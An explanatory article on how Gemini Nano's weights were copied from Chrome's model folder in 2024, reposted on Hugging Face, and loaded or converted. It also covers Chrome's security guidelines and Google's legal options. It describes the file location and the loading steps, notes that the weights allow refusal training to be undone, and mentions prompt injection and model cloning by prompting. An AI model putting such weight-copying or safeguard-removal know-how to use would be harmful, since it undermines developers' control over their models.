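# The extraction of Gemini Nano's weights from Google Chrome

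## How Gemini Nano came to be stored on users' computers

Gemini Nano is the smallest language model in Google's Gemini family. Google made it to run on phones and computers, while the larger Gemini models run on Google's servers. When Google began testing Nano in preview versions of its Chrome browser, the file that holds the model was stored on every participant's computer. Google had never offered this file for public download, but in June 2024, when testing had just begun, users copied it and posted it on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models.

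A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model text and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. People usually give a model's size as its number of weights. The software that runs a model is fairly generic. It puts the input through a long series of multiplications with the weights to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. So anyone who has the weights and a program that can read them can run the model.

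Many companies keep their models' weights private. Training is expensive, and a rival that obtains the weights gets the trained model for free. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can also see every request, refuse some of them, and change or withdraw the model at any time. It loses this control over any copy that others obtain. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, for instance until it stops refusing requests its maker trained it to refuse, and can search for inputs that make it misbehave. Some developers do publish a model's weights, and such a model is usually called an open-weight model.

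An on-device model is one that the user's own machine stores and runs. Its weights must be on that machine because the model uses practically all of them to produce each token, and a browser with no connection cannot fetch them from Google. They have to be in the computer's memory while the model runs, and on its disk if the model is to survive a restart. Android Authority's *Here's how to enable Gemini Nano in Chrome for offline, instant chats* (2024) describes a test that any user could repeat, in which Nano still answered a message sent after the chat page had loaded and the computer had been disconnected from the internet.

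The difficulty is size, because models commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so three billion weights take about 6 GB. *Optimizing LLMs Using Quantization for Mobile Execution* (2025) gives this figure for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. Quantization shrinks the file by storing each weight in fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so a typical scheme stores one scale factor for a block of weights and replaces each weight with the small whole number that, multiplied by the scale factor, comes closest to it. With a scale factor of 0.05, a weight of 0.137 is stored as 3 and read back as 0.15. Nearly every weight changes slightly, but the model usually still works. In *Revolutionizing Mobile Interaction* (2023), a model of about three billion parameters shrank from 5.17 GB at 16 bits to 1.6 GB at 4 bits. The smaller version sometimes picked the wrong tag when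 turning a request into an action on the phone, though the original also had faults.

### Gemini Nano before Chrome

*Gemini* (Google's Gemini Team, 2023) introduced Nano in two sizes, Nano-1 with 1.8 billion parameters for devices with little memory and Nano-2 with 3.25 billion for devices with more. The team trained both by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one and so learns more than it would from the same text alone. It then quantized them to 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight. At that size the weights take up roughly 0.9 GB and 1.6 GB, plus some space for the scale factors and any parts kept at higher precision. The team presented the models as good for their size at summarization, reading comprehension and text completion.

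Gemini Nano first appeared on Android. According to *On-Device Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, a system service called AICore distributes the model and runs it for apps, much as the phone provides them with its location. By mid-2024, Nano had few uses. Android Authority mentions suggested replies in Google's keyboard app and summaries in its voice recorder.

Google did not publish Nano's weights, although it helped people run other models on their own devices. *Large Language Models On-Device with MediaPipe and TensorFlow Lite* (Sherwood and Lee, 2024) announced a Google tool for this, which supported four "openly available" models: Google's own Gemma, Phi 2, Falcon and Stable LM. Developers could convert the weights of any of these and ship them with an app. For Nano, the same announcement referred developers to AICore and an application form. A year later, the survey *Distributed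 LLMs and Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) gave the commands for loading Microsoft's small Phi models, but for Gemini Nano it included only a note that the code was not publicly available.

The two Google families later became more similar. In a Chrome developers' discussion, *Will Gemma 3n be built in Chrome?*, a reply quotes Google's statement that the open model Gemma 3n and the next generation of Nano share an architecture. However, two models with the same architecture, or layout of the calculation, can have entirely different weights, so the release of Gemma 3n was not a release of Nano.

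### The 2024 preview

Google announced Nano's move to desktop computers at I/O, its developer conference, in May 2024. The model would come with Chrome, and websites would be able to use it. Google's sign-up form for the early preview programme described the model as running locally on "most modern desktop and laptops with Chrome". The change log in the programme's guide, *Built-in AI Early Preview Program* (Baheux, Steiner and Klepper, 2024), begins on 29 May. By 31 May, Windows Report's *Google Chrome gears up for built-in Gemini Nano AI* (2024) had reported the new setting in Canary.

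Canary and Dev are early test versions of Chrome that anyone can install, so the programme's sign-up did little to restrict access. *Trying out Chrome's Gemini API* (2024), from the web developer newsletter Browsertech Digest, noted that applicants had to have a project in mind. Its writer had none but got access by following a method that someone on Twitter had found for Canary.

The method consisted mainly of setting two flags, which are switches that turn experimental browser functions on or off (Baheux and Klepper, 2024, *Participate in the Chrome built-in AI experiment*). One enabled the on-device model. The guide told users to set it to "Enabled BypassPerfRequirement", whose name suggests that it skips Chrome's test of whether the machine is fast enough. The other flag enabled the Prompt API, which lets a web page send text to the model. After a restart, the user could open Chrome's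 list of components and look for an entry called "Optimization Guide On Device Model".

Accounts differ on which version of Chrome first included Gemini Nano. Google (2024) wrote in its I/O announcement that Nano would be part of desktop Chrome "From Chrome 126", and Browsertech Digest repeated this in June. According to the preview guide, the Prompt API was available from 127. Liebel (2024), in *Local Small Language Models in the Browser*, narrows that to build 127.0.6512.0, and Android Authority also places the first sighting in Canary 127. None of these three sources describes the model working in 126. Most likely, Google planned to include Nano in 126, but people outside the company could first use it in 127. Version 128 also appears in accounts because the preview guide's setup steps required build 128.0.6545.0 or newer.

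### How Chrome fetches and stores the model

Chrome downloads Gemini Nano when something in the browser asks for it, now usually a web page or an extension. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the download starts the first time a page calls the `create()` function of any feature that depends on Nano. In the early weeks of the preview, switching on the flag was enough to start the download and calling the function did not start it, so a user in early June 2024 could get the file without a web page or any code. According to the guide's change log for 28 June 2024, Chrome then began waiting for a page to ask for a session as well.

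Chrome then checks whether the computer can run the model. The preview required 22 GB of free disk space, 4 GB of video memory and a connection without a data cap. Baheux and colleagues explain in the guide that the disk figure has little to do with the model's size and was chosen to leave an ample margin. Android Authority put the download at roughly 2 GB, which fits Nano-2 better than Nano-1, but the guide gives no parameter count, and Browsertech Digest could not tell which of the two it was running. By 2025 the check was more elaborate. Chrome ran a small graphics program to estimate the speed of the graphics processor, then chose between variants with about 4 billion and about 2 billion parameters. It could fall back on the main processor if that was strong enough, and otherwise it downloaded nothing.

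Chrome downloads Gemini Nano through its component updater, which keeps parts of the browser up to date. According to Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, the updater checks Google's servers for the latest version of each component, downloads it as a signed ZIP archive and registers it with the browser. The signature lets Chrome confirm who made the archive and that nobody has altered it, but does not hide the contents.

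Several pieces of evidence indicate that Chrome downloads Nano through its component updater. The model has its own entry in the browser's list of components, and a Chromium (2024) source file connects Chrome's AI features to an on-device model installer in the component updater's directory. Organizations can also forbid the download through a policy setting. According to the setting's description, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *GenAI local foundational model must be disabled* (2025), turning off component updates also prevents the download.

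Chrome stores the files in a folder called OptGuideOnDeviceModel. *Removing the model* (Beaufort and Steiner, 2025) discusses how to delete it by hand. Beaufort's copy was in the Chrome Canary folder of a Mac, inside the directory where macOS applications keep their data, and Steiner identifies the key file as weights.bin. According to Android Authority, the folder is in Chrome's "User Data" directory on Windows, and the file had grown to between 3 and 4 GB by 2026. *Looking Inside Chromium's On-Device AI Stack* (Marian, 2026) traces the folder's name to about 2017, when the Optimization Guide was a service that gave Chrome hints for loading pages faster. Around 2019 Chrome's developers added a small prediction model to it, and they have since reused the same system for other models.

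Chrome deletes the model from the folder when disk space runs low and replaces it when Google releases a new version, so anyone who copies the folder after an update gets the whole new model. Each replacement is a complete download because the weights can differ so much between versions that sending only the changes would barely reduce the download size.

Chrome thus stored Nano's weights separately from the browser program, contrary to a common description of the leak. Browsertech Digest mentioned "an unofficial dump of the weights extracted from the Chrome binary", meaning the browser program itself, and others have used similar wording. Google's own wording can also mislead, since a brochure for its business customers describes Nano as "packaged with Chrome". Google's *The Prompt API* (2025) explains that the API is part of Chrome but the model is a separate download. One reason Chromium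 gives for having components is to keep large pieces out of the installer. Nano's weights were in their own file, with a name that identified them. Copying them therefore took less skill than extracting them from a compiled program, where someone would first have had to find them.

### What web pages can do with the model

Web pages and extensions use the model through functions that Google calls the built-in AI APIs. Some do one job, such as summarizing or proofreading, while the Prompt API is for general use. In the 2024 preview, a page could open a session, send it text, receive the answer whole or piece by piece, and adjust two settings that control how varied the answers are. By default the model took in 1,024 tokens at a time, although the guide gives its theoretical limit as 32,000. Later versions accept images and sound and can force the answer into a fixed format. Google lists the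 Prompt API for extensions from Chrome 138 and for web pages from Chrome 148. Bogadi (2026) announced the move to web pages in *Intent to Ship* in April 2026. According to MDN's developer reference page, *Prompt API*, two other browser vendors oppose the API.

A few of the single-purpose functions need more than the base model. The Proofreader API uses an adapter, a small extra set of weights that specializes a model for one task. Google makes its adapters with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's large tables of weights unchanged and adds to each a correction, the product of two thin tables. A square table with 2,048 rows holds about 4.2 million numbers, while two tables of 2,048 by 8 hold 32,768 in total, less than one percent as many. Chrome downloads an adapter only when a page requests a function that uses it. An adapter works only with the base model that Google trained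 it for, so each new version of Nano needs new adapters.

No function in the published interface returns the weights of the base model or of an adapter. Pages cannot choose which model they get, as Liebel observed, and they cannot query which version of Nano is installed. This is partly deliberate. Web Machine Learning, the group that develops the API in public, states in its explainer that one goal is to hide the model's details from developers as far as possible, so that the same page can work with whatever model a browser provides. The preview did not fully achieve this, since its guide taught developers to type the model's own end-of-turn marker into their prompts.

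These limits apply only to web pages, which Chrome already prevents from reading the disk freely. The computer's owner can open Chrome's data directory in a file manager and copy its contents.

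## What the posted files show about the extraction

By 16 June 2024, less than three weeks after the first entry in the preview guide's change log, someone had copied the model's files from Chrome and put them online. The earliest known dated copy is wave-on-discord's *gemini-nano* (2024), a repository on Hugging Face, which is a folder of files with a public change history. An entry for 16 June reads "Upload 5 files". The largest item was weights.bin, at 1.78 GB. The rest was a folder of metadata and three files of 66, 182 and 253 bytes, including a manifest, which describes a component to Chrome. The uploader had apparently copied the component's whole folder.

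Other people may have copied the model earlier. Hugging Face users can delete their repositories, and the file could have been shared in private chats before anyone posted it. The component's version number gives a rough idea of how early. In *Chrome Dev Channel で Gemini Nano をオンデバイス LLM として試す*, a Japanese developer, hata, describes installing the model through Chrome Dev and getting version 2024.6.5.2205, which looks like a date, 5 June 2024. If the posted file belongs to that version, someone copied it between 5 and 16 June.

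More copies appeared within days. oongaboongahacker posted a weights.bin, also 1.78 GB, in *Gemini-Nano*. The exact upload date is uncertain because Hugging Face gives most dates only in the form "27 days ago", but the file was there by about 25 June, when adarshxs added 122 lines to the repository's description in *Update README.md*. At around the same time, nirajandhakal posted a third copy in *Gemini-nano* and tagged it with the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse and sell a work. Only the owner of a work can grant such a licence, so the tag gave nobody any rights. Another uploader bluntly disclaimed ownership and linked to Google's policy on the use of generative AI.

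Browsertech Digest had come across a posted copy of the weights by 25 June, and Smol AI's *gemini-nano*, a page of summaries from an AI newsletter, mentions the posted weights in an item on Chrome Canary. By November 2024 wave-on-discord's repository had 102 likes, and in March 2025 oongaboongahacker's had 19. The number of people who downloaded the weights is unknown.

### Copying and running the file

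*GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, the description page of one of the copies, gives the file's location on Windows as the user's own application data, under Canary's "Chrome SxS" folder. The uploader wrote, "Just extracted the model weights stored as a .bin file." Extraction here meant finding an ordinary file and copying it. The instructions include no password, decryption or special tool.

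Running the model outside Chrome required a program that could read the file. Google had published one three months earlier, when Sherwood and Lee announced MediaPipe, a tool for running open models on phones, computers and web pages. Developers normally have to convert a model's weights to TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for models on small devices, before MediaPipe can load them. Chrome's weights.bin already seemed to be in this format, so it didn't need to be converted.

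The uploader's instructions reuse Google's sample page for MediaPipe almost unchanged. The user saves the page's two files, changes one line to point to weights.bin, and starts a small web server on the same computer with a single Python command. The page then opens in Chrome with an input box, a button and an answer box. It also has optional settings for the random seed and the number of tokens the model handles, which Chrome's preview did not let web pages change. With a fixed seed, a user can reproduce an answer and study what changes it.

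The sample page loads weights.bin and no other model file. The tokenizer, which converts text to tokens and back, must therefore be in that file with the weights. The file also cannot have been meaningfully encrypted, because MediaPipe has no key to decrypt it.

All this assumes that the instructions worked, but they come without a sample of the model's output. PromptLayer's *gemini-nano*, a catalogue entry about wave-on-discord's repository, also says the model can be loaded in MediaPipe, but it appears to summarize the uploader's description without testing it. Still, two uploaders seem to have reported that the model loads in MediaPipe, as one would expect of a Google file in a Google format.

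Few people had a strong reason to try, because anyone with Chrome Canary could use the model in the browser, and better-documented models of similar size were free to download. One commenter on a July post by Xenova (2024), a Hugging Face employee, called Gemini Nano "rubbish" and recommended Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Another followed every step but could not get Gemini Nano to start in Chrome.

### Converting the file for research software

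MediaPipe takes in text and returns text. Training the model further or studying its internals requires the individual weights in a format that research software can open. The usual format is safetensors, which stores each table of weights with its name, dimensions and numbers.

Turning weights.bin into a working safetensors model involves two problems. The first is to work out where each table begins in the file, how the file packs two 4-bit numbers into each byte, and which scale factors belong to which weights. The second is to reproduce the architecture, the exact sequence of calculations that uses those tables. A safetensors file does not include the architecture. Research software has its own code for each known architecture and looks up which one to use in a small configuration file. No such code was public for Gemini Nano. Dejan's *What does Gemini think about your brand?* says the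 "model definition is a secret", although the weights are on the user's machine.

The Hugging Face user QuietImpostor made progress on the layout and posted a 13 GB conversion, *Gemini-Nano-Safetensors / model.safetensors*, which another user had linked to by 23 July 2024. That autumn, QuietImpostor posted the 6.49 GB *Gemini-Nano-Safetensors-V2*, followed about a month later by the conversion script, 11.6 kB of Python. The script converts in the opposite direction from Google's tools, which turn open models into Google's own format.

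People got stuck on the architecture. In the thread *how to quantize to GGUF quantization*, a user wanted the model in GGUF, the format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. Someone suggested that QuietImpostor's conversion might make this possible. One reply was "Probably not as we don't have the source code to Gemini". Another participant asked what was stopping them from writing the code themselves, now that they had the weights, and was told that it would be "very very very hard".

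The dimensions of the tables show the number of layers and the width of each, among other things, but not every detail of how a layer combines its inputs or represents word order. If one of these details is wrong, a program may run without any error and produce nonsense, which gives the person debugging it few clues to the cause.

In *QuietImpostor/Gemini-Nano-Safetensors-V2*, Johntaber asked mradermacher, a user who makes quantized versions of other people's models, to quantize the later conversion. mradermacher agreed, but the attempt failed because the configuration file did not specify an architecture, so neither llama.cpp nor the Transformers library could identify the type of model. A reply in the thread said this was "to be expected" because the code to run the model "doesn't exist yet". In late November 2024, a user of QuietImpostor's first conversion opened a thread called "Error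 when running". No converted copy is known to have produced correct text.

The conversions made the weights easier to open and, in principle, to compare with those of other models. But the original file in MediaPipe was more useful for getting responses from Gemini Nano.

### What the file sizes show

Google has never stated which of the two original Nano models Chrome's preview used. The sizes of the posted files give some evidence. A file's size is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bits for each, divided by eight to get bytes:

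| Bits per weight | 1.8 billion weights (Nano-1) | 3.25 billion weights (Nano-2) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 GB | 1.6 GB |
| 8 | 1.8 GB | 3.25 GB |
| 16 | 3.6 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 32 | 7.2 GB | 13 GB |

The original 1.78 GB file could hold either Nano-1 at 8 bits or Nano-2 at 4 bits, with about 0.15 GB left over in the second case for scale factors, the tokenizer and any tables kept at higher precision. Nano-2 is more likely, because Google's technical report on Gemini describes both models as quantized to 4 bits, and at that size Nano-1 would fill only half the file.

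The sizes of the converted files point the same way. At 32 bits (four bytes) per weight, 13 GB is 3.25 billion weights. At 16 bits, 6.49 GB is 3.245 billion. Nano-1 would give neither size at either precision. A careless script that split every byte of the 1.78 GB file into two numbers would produce 3.56 billion numbers, which at 32 bits each would take up 14.2 GB rather than 13 GB.

The model was probably Nano-2, but this inference depends on QuietImpostor having read the layout correctly, and nobody has confirmed that by getting the converted model to work. It is also unclear what "V2" means. By November 2024 people were posting a newer, larger model from Chrome as "v2", and QuietImpostor's second conversion may have started from that one. If so, only the 13 GB file is evidence about the model that people copied in June.

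The conversions are much larger than the original but contain no more information. In the earlier example, a scale factor of 0.05 turned a weight of 0.137 into a 3. The conversion script multiplies 3 by 0.05 and writes 0.15, which now takes up 16 or 32 bits. It cannot recover 0.137, because Google's quantization turned every weight between 0.125 and 0.175 into the same 3, and the file does not record how they differed.

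The larger file is still useful for further training. Training changes each weight by tiny amounts, and with only 16 possible values, rounding would erase most of those changes, so training software usually works with 16 or 32 bits per weight. The user who asked for a GGUF version wanted instead to shrink the model again, and at 4 bits would have ended up with a file about as large as the one Chrome had downloaded.

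### Whether the file was genuine

One participant in the GGUF thread thought the model was fake because, according to someone on the staff, Hugging Face would have deleted a real one within half an hour. The argument is weak because it relies on a second-hand account of how fast Hugging Face acts, and a website can leave a file up for many reasons. In November, five months after the upload, wave-on-discord's copy was still there.

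There is better evidence on the other side. In *Chrome Prompt Playground* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison, who had no evident connection with the uploaders, reported on 3 July that Canary had downloaded a model file of about 1.7 GB to the OptGuideOnDeviceModel folder on a Mac. The posted file is 1.78 GB, but the small difference may come from the units. Some programs count a gigabyte as 1,073,741,824 bytes instead of a billion, and would show the posted file as 1.66 GB.

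The posted copies also agree in size, but some may be copies of each other, and files of equal size can have different contents. A hash, which is a short code that a program computes from every byte of a file, would be a stricter test because changing even one byte gives a different code. oongaboongahacker's page for weights.bin includes a hash, and anyone with the same version of the model on disk could have checked it against their own file, but no one is known to have done so.

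The small files that wave-on-discord posted include a fingerprint, "1." followed by 64 characters, the length of a common type of hash. Someone could use it to match the upload with a particular release of the Chrome component. It does not by itself prove that the weights are authentic, since a forger could have put a real fingerprint next to a fake weights.bin.

The reports that the file loads in MediaPipe are stronger evidence that it is genuine. A file of random numbers would not give readable answers. A forger could have renamed another model that MediaPipe supports, but that model would have had to match the real file's size, and there was little apparent reason to bother when anyone could get the real file free by installing Canary. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) confirmed that the weights.bin in Chrome's folder is Gemini Nano. The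 copies from 2024 could still have been altered, but they are very probably what their uploaders described.

### Other parts and later versions

People copied adapter weights as well as the base model. In about June 2024, wave-on-discord posted a 119 MB file of them in the repository *gemini-nano-adapter*. If each weight takes 16 bits, the file holds about 60 million weights, less than 2 percent as many as Nano-2. Smol AI's item mentions "base and instruct-tuned" weights, which may be a loose description of the two repositories. Instruct-tuned models are trained to follow instructions, and according to PromptLayer's entry, the base file already had some of that training.

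The adapter came with a 3.38 kB configuration file. Dejan opened a file of the same name in a later version of Chrome and found the approximate text of Google's scam detection prompt, which begins by describing the model as a web page text scanner. Someone who copies Chrome's folders can therefore get Google's instructions for the model as well as the model's weights.

Xenova's *gemini-nano* repository contains the tokenizer and a short configuration file, but no weights. A tokenizer is useful by itself, for example for counting the tokens in a text. The repository's Hugging Face page listed 401 downloads in one month, the only download figure available. QuietImpostor's second conversion includes four tokenizer files that are the same sizes as Xenova's, so they probably came from that repository.

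In early November 2024, dejanseo posted another 1.78 GB weights.bin in *gemini_nano_v1*. The accompanying manifest is one byte longer than wave-on-discord's and the configuration file is 16 bytes longer, which suggests a fresh copy from a slightly later release. dejanseo also included optimization_guide_internal.dll, a 7.62 MB compiled library from Chrome that apparently runs the model. Google does not publish the library's source code. If the library does run the model, it contains the calculation that the people working on conversions lacked, but as machine instructions that someone would have to decode.

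The newer model was online by the same month. dejanseo's *gemini_nano_v2 / weights.bin* is 3.17 GB, nearly twice the size of the first. More than a year later, on 12 January 2026, SanFengLee uploaded six more files (*Upload 6 files*) to a repository called gemini-nano-from-chrome, which had two likes.

Microlink, which makes browser automation tools, explains to developers how to copy the model's folder from desktop Chrome to Chrome for Testing, a version of the browser for automated tests that does not download the model itself. Developers also have to copy a second folder, which holds the adaptations for each function. The missing architecture is not a problem here because Chrome for Testing already has the code to run the model.

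## What Google said and did

Google does not appear to have commented publicly on the June 2024 copying, and no takedown notice for the posted files is publicly known. Google could still have asked Hugging Face privately to remove the files and been refused. Even a formal notice might never have become public. Lumen, a research database at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, holds millions of takedown requests, but companies share them voluntarily. Google says it may send Lumen the notices it receives, which would not include a notice it sent to another company.

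Meta acted more visibly in a similar case. After the weights of its LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, it sent a copyright notice to the code-sharing site GitHub over a program that downloaded the weights. GitHub publishes the notices it receives.

If Google asked for the Nano files to be taken down, it did not get all of them removed quickly. wave-on-discord's copy was still up after five months, and oongaboongahacker's repository was still up after nine. The description page *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0* was online on 12 July 2026, about two years after the first uploads. Its weights file may have been online too, but the page could have stayed up after the file was deleted.

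### Whom Chrome protects

The most informative document on Google's position is Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome*, a set of rules for Chrome's programmers. It states that "It is not possible to prevent people using Chrome from seeing model weights". The guidelines say the same of a model's predictions, meaning its outputs, because such protection is not feasible on users' devices.

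The sentence follows from Chrome's threat model, the developers' assumptions about who might attack the browser and what they need to protect. They typically assume that the attacker is a malicious website and that the user needs protection. The guidelines therefore mainly aim to prevent a website from running code of its choice on the user's computer or obtaining the user's information from another website.

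Language models create new ways to do both. The software that runs a model is usually written in a language where a small programming mistake can let malicious input corrupt memory. The guidelines therefore require models that process complex, untrusted data to run in a sandbox, a process with very few permissions. A web page can also contain text written to manipulate the model, so developers must assume that anyone who controls part of a model's input controls all of its output. Because several websites share one model, traces of one site's requests could also leak to another.

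The guidelines call for protecting the weights themselves only when a model has learned from data on the user's device and its weights might reveal something about that person. For models from Google, the concern is authenticity. If Chrome can verify where a model came from, for instance through the component updater, developers may consider it as safe as the rest of Chrome. The check protects users from tampered models.

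Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* (2017) make the same distinction. They list a bug that lets web content read local files as an example of the highest severity, for which the developers aim to get a fix to all Chrome users in under 30 days. A website that used such a bug to read weights.bin would therefore cause an emergency, mainly because it could also read the user's private files. Copying weights.bin in a file manager does not exploit a bug.

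Chromium's *Security rules*, a list of published policies, includes the guidelines for large models and refers readers to a security FAQ for the project's position on local attackers. That position, which is older than Gemini Nano, is that Chrome cannot defend itself against someone logged in to the computer as the user, because that person can read Chrome's files and alter the browser.

Chrome's developers sometimes make local files harder to read. *Q1 2024 Summary from Chrome Security* (Taylor, 2024) describes "app-bound encryption", a Windows feature that makes it harder for malware on the same computer to extract cookies and other secrets from Chrome. Malware can still steal them, but it has to use methods that are easier to detect. So "not possible" in the guidelines is true of complete protection, but partial protection was available, and Chrome's developers were already building it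 for users' secrets. A stolen login cookie can give a thief access to a user's account, whereas a copied model harms only Google, if anyone.

Chromium's developers could have written the sentence about weights before or after the leak. If they wrote it before June 2024, then when Google released Nano, it had already accepted in its own security rules that users could see the weights. If they wrote it later, it may have been a response to the copying. The earliest dated copy of the guidelines from Chromium is from 1 October 2025, so the sentence existed by then. The guidelines open with a prediction that large models "will find uses in Chromium and the web", which suggests an early date, but only weakly, since people often leave such introductions unchanged for years. Taylor does not mention the guidelines among the security team's work in early 2024, but a summary of a whole quarter could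 easily omit one short document.

Even without the guidelines, Google's security engineers would probably have known from Chrome's older position on local attackers that users could read the file. It is less clear whether the managers who approved the preview considered this and, if so, whether they thought copying would matter.

### Google's legal options

The simplest legal claim against the uploaders was probably breach of contract. Google's general terms of service also apply to Chrome. The version that took effect on 22 May 2024, a week before the first entry in the preview guide's change log, barred users from copying or distributing any part of Google's software. It also barred them from reverse engineering Google's machine learning models to extract proprietary information, except where the law allows. Posting weights.bin very likely broke the first rule. The policy that one uploader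 linked to limits how people may use Google's generative AI and does not give anyone permission to redistribute a model.

But a contract binds only the people who agree to it, and Hugging Face had not agreed to Chrome's terms by hosting a file. Google would have had to identify the pseudonymous uploaders and show its losses from the breach, and a judgment against them would not have removed copies that others had already downloaded.

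Copyright would have been more useful, because it applies to everyone. Whether it covers model weights is disputed, and American courts had not settled the question when users posted the files.

The argument against copyright protection is that nobody wrote the weights. Copyright protects original works of authorship, and in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about an alphabetical telephone directory, the US Supreme Court held that hard work alone does not create copyright. The cost of training a model would therefore not be enough. Training sets the weights automatically, and no person chooses the individual values. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that a work needs a human author. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, concludes that weights are largely not copyrightable and that this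 undermines the licences companies attach to their models, since there may be no copyright to license.

Those who argue that copyright protects weights compare them to compiled software. A compiler turns a programmer's source code into a long series of numbers that no human chose individually. Copyright still covers the result, as a federal appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983). US law defines a computer program as instructions that a computer uses directly or indirectly to bring about a result, and weights arguably fit that definition. The people who train a model also make creative choices when they select the texts, decide how much of each kind to include, and write or pick the example answers that the model learns to imitate.

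The question is whether those choices are still present in the weights. A compiler translates what the programmer wrote, so the compiled program keeps the logic of the source code. It is much harder to trace any of Nano's weights to a decision by someone at Google, and other people wrote much of the text that such models train on. The answer may also differ between countries. In 2024, British law recognized copyright in computer-generated works with no human author and gave it to whoever made the arrangements for creating the work, which would favour Google.

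A takedown notice could have led to a lawsuit over whether copyright covers model weights. Under US law, the sender of a copyright notice must state that it acts for the copyright owner. The website normally removes the file, but if the uploader objects, the website can restore it within a few weeks unless the owner sues. Google might then have had to sue over a small preview model that it would soon replace, and losing would have weakened its claim to much more valuable models. This would have been a sensible reason to leave the copies alone, but there is no evidence that it was Google's reason.

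Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Anyone who installed a test browser and set two flags received the weights from Google in a form that Google's own public software could load. Google could have cited its terms of service as a precaution, but a court might well have found that insufficient. Federal law also does not count reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret.

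Wide distribution further weakens a trade secret claim. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, an industry group tried to stop a man from posting a program that decrypted DVDs. A California appeals court lifted the preliminary order against him in 2004 because the program had spread so widely that it had probably lost any protection as a secret. Google would have faced the same problem once several copies of Nano were public. The copying did not expose Google's training data or training methods, which could remain trade secrets.

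The last option was the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Whether weights can be copyrighted is disputed, and weights.bin apparently had no access control. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a printer maker argued that a rival's chip bypassed the check that controlled access to the printer's software. A federal appeals court disagreed, partly because anyone who had bought the printer could read the software from its memory. Anyone who had installed Chrome Canary could likewise read weights.bin from the disk.

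### Nano after the copying

Google kept storing the model in a file that users could find. By May 2026, ordinary Chrome was downloading a weights.bin of about 4 GB, so people who wanted a copy no longer needed a test version of the browser. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* describes how a reporter found the file in the Chrome folder of one Mac. It appeared on a second Mac shortly after an update to Chrome 148.

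Google also published the engine that runs Gemini Nano in Chrome and on some of its other devices. On 24 September 2025, *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* (Chen and Iyengar, 2025) announced that developers could now use this open-source engine, LiteRT-LM, directly.

LiteRT-LM lets many browser functions share one copy of the weights. Chen and Iyengar explain that a device cannot practically hold a separate model with billions of parameters for each task, such as summarizing or chatting. Instead, a component called the Engine loads the base model once, and each task gets its own Session, which holds the conversation so far and any adapter the task needs. To change tasks, the Engine saves one Session's state and restores another's. It can also clone a Session in less than 10 milliseconds, because the clone uses the original's stored intermediate results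 until either Session needs to change them. A person who copies the base file therefore gets the main part of every function that depends on Nano.

In 2024, people who wanted to run Nano outside Chrome had only MediaPipe and a compiled library they could not easily read. With LiteRT-LM, they can read the code of an engine Google uses for Nano and build their own programs from its parts. The announcement does not mention the files from 2024, so it is unclear whether LiteRT-LM can open them. The release does not mean that Google approved of the copying. LiteRT-LM also runs open-weight models such as Gemma and Qwen, which gave Google a good reason to publish it anyway.

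### Gemma and Gemini Nano

In May 2025, Google announced that its open-weight model Gemma 3n and the next Nano would share an architecture. A participant in the discussion *Will Gemma 3n be built in Chrome?* then asked whether Gemma could make the Prompt API part of the open-source Chromium browser as well as Chrome. Kenji Baheux, a Chrome product manager, made no promise but asked whether a shared Gemma model would be enough for most needs.

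Gemini Nano's connection to Google's open Gemma models became closer with Gemma 4. In *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, published on 2 April 2026, Chou and Chang (2026) called the new models "the foundation for the next generation of Gemini Nano". They promised that code written for Gemma 4 would work automatically on devices with Gemini Nano 4, which were due later that year. Google (2026) used the term "base model" in another post. According to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026), Nano 4 Fast is based on Gemma 4 E2B and the more capable Nano 4 Full on Gemma 4 E4B.

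A model derived from a base model normally starts with the base model's weights, which its developer then changes through further training, quantization or both. Sharing an architecture does not by itself make two models' weights similar. Google describes Nano 4 as optimized for performance and quality on Android, so its weights are probably close to Gemma 4's but not identical. Google's announcements do not specify how large the changes are. Someone with both sets of weights could measure the changes by subtracting one set from the other, after allowing for rounding from quantization.

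The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone* notes that Gemma 4 has the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. A competitor can therefore legally download the models that Nano 4 is based on, and copying Nano 4 from a phone would add only Google's later changes. The Gemma 4 licence does not cover the model that users copied in 2024. The announcements are about Android and do not establish which model Chrome will use.

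### Cloning by prompting and the download dispute

In February 2026, Google reported that "commercially motivated" actors had tried to copy Gemini another way, by sending it large numbers of prompts, according to Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026). One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts in various non-English languages, apparently to collect answers for training a cheaper model. Google called this "model extraction" and considered it intellectual property theft.

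The term is confusing here because the people who posted Nano's weights also spoke of extraction. Prompting a model produces examples of its output, and a second model trained on them becomes an imperfect imitation with different weights. Copying weights.bin produces the exact model in one step, so the copier obtains more of the model this way, though Google is not known to have protested the copying of Nano.

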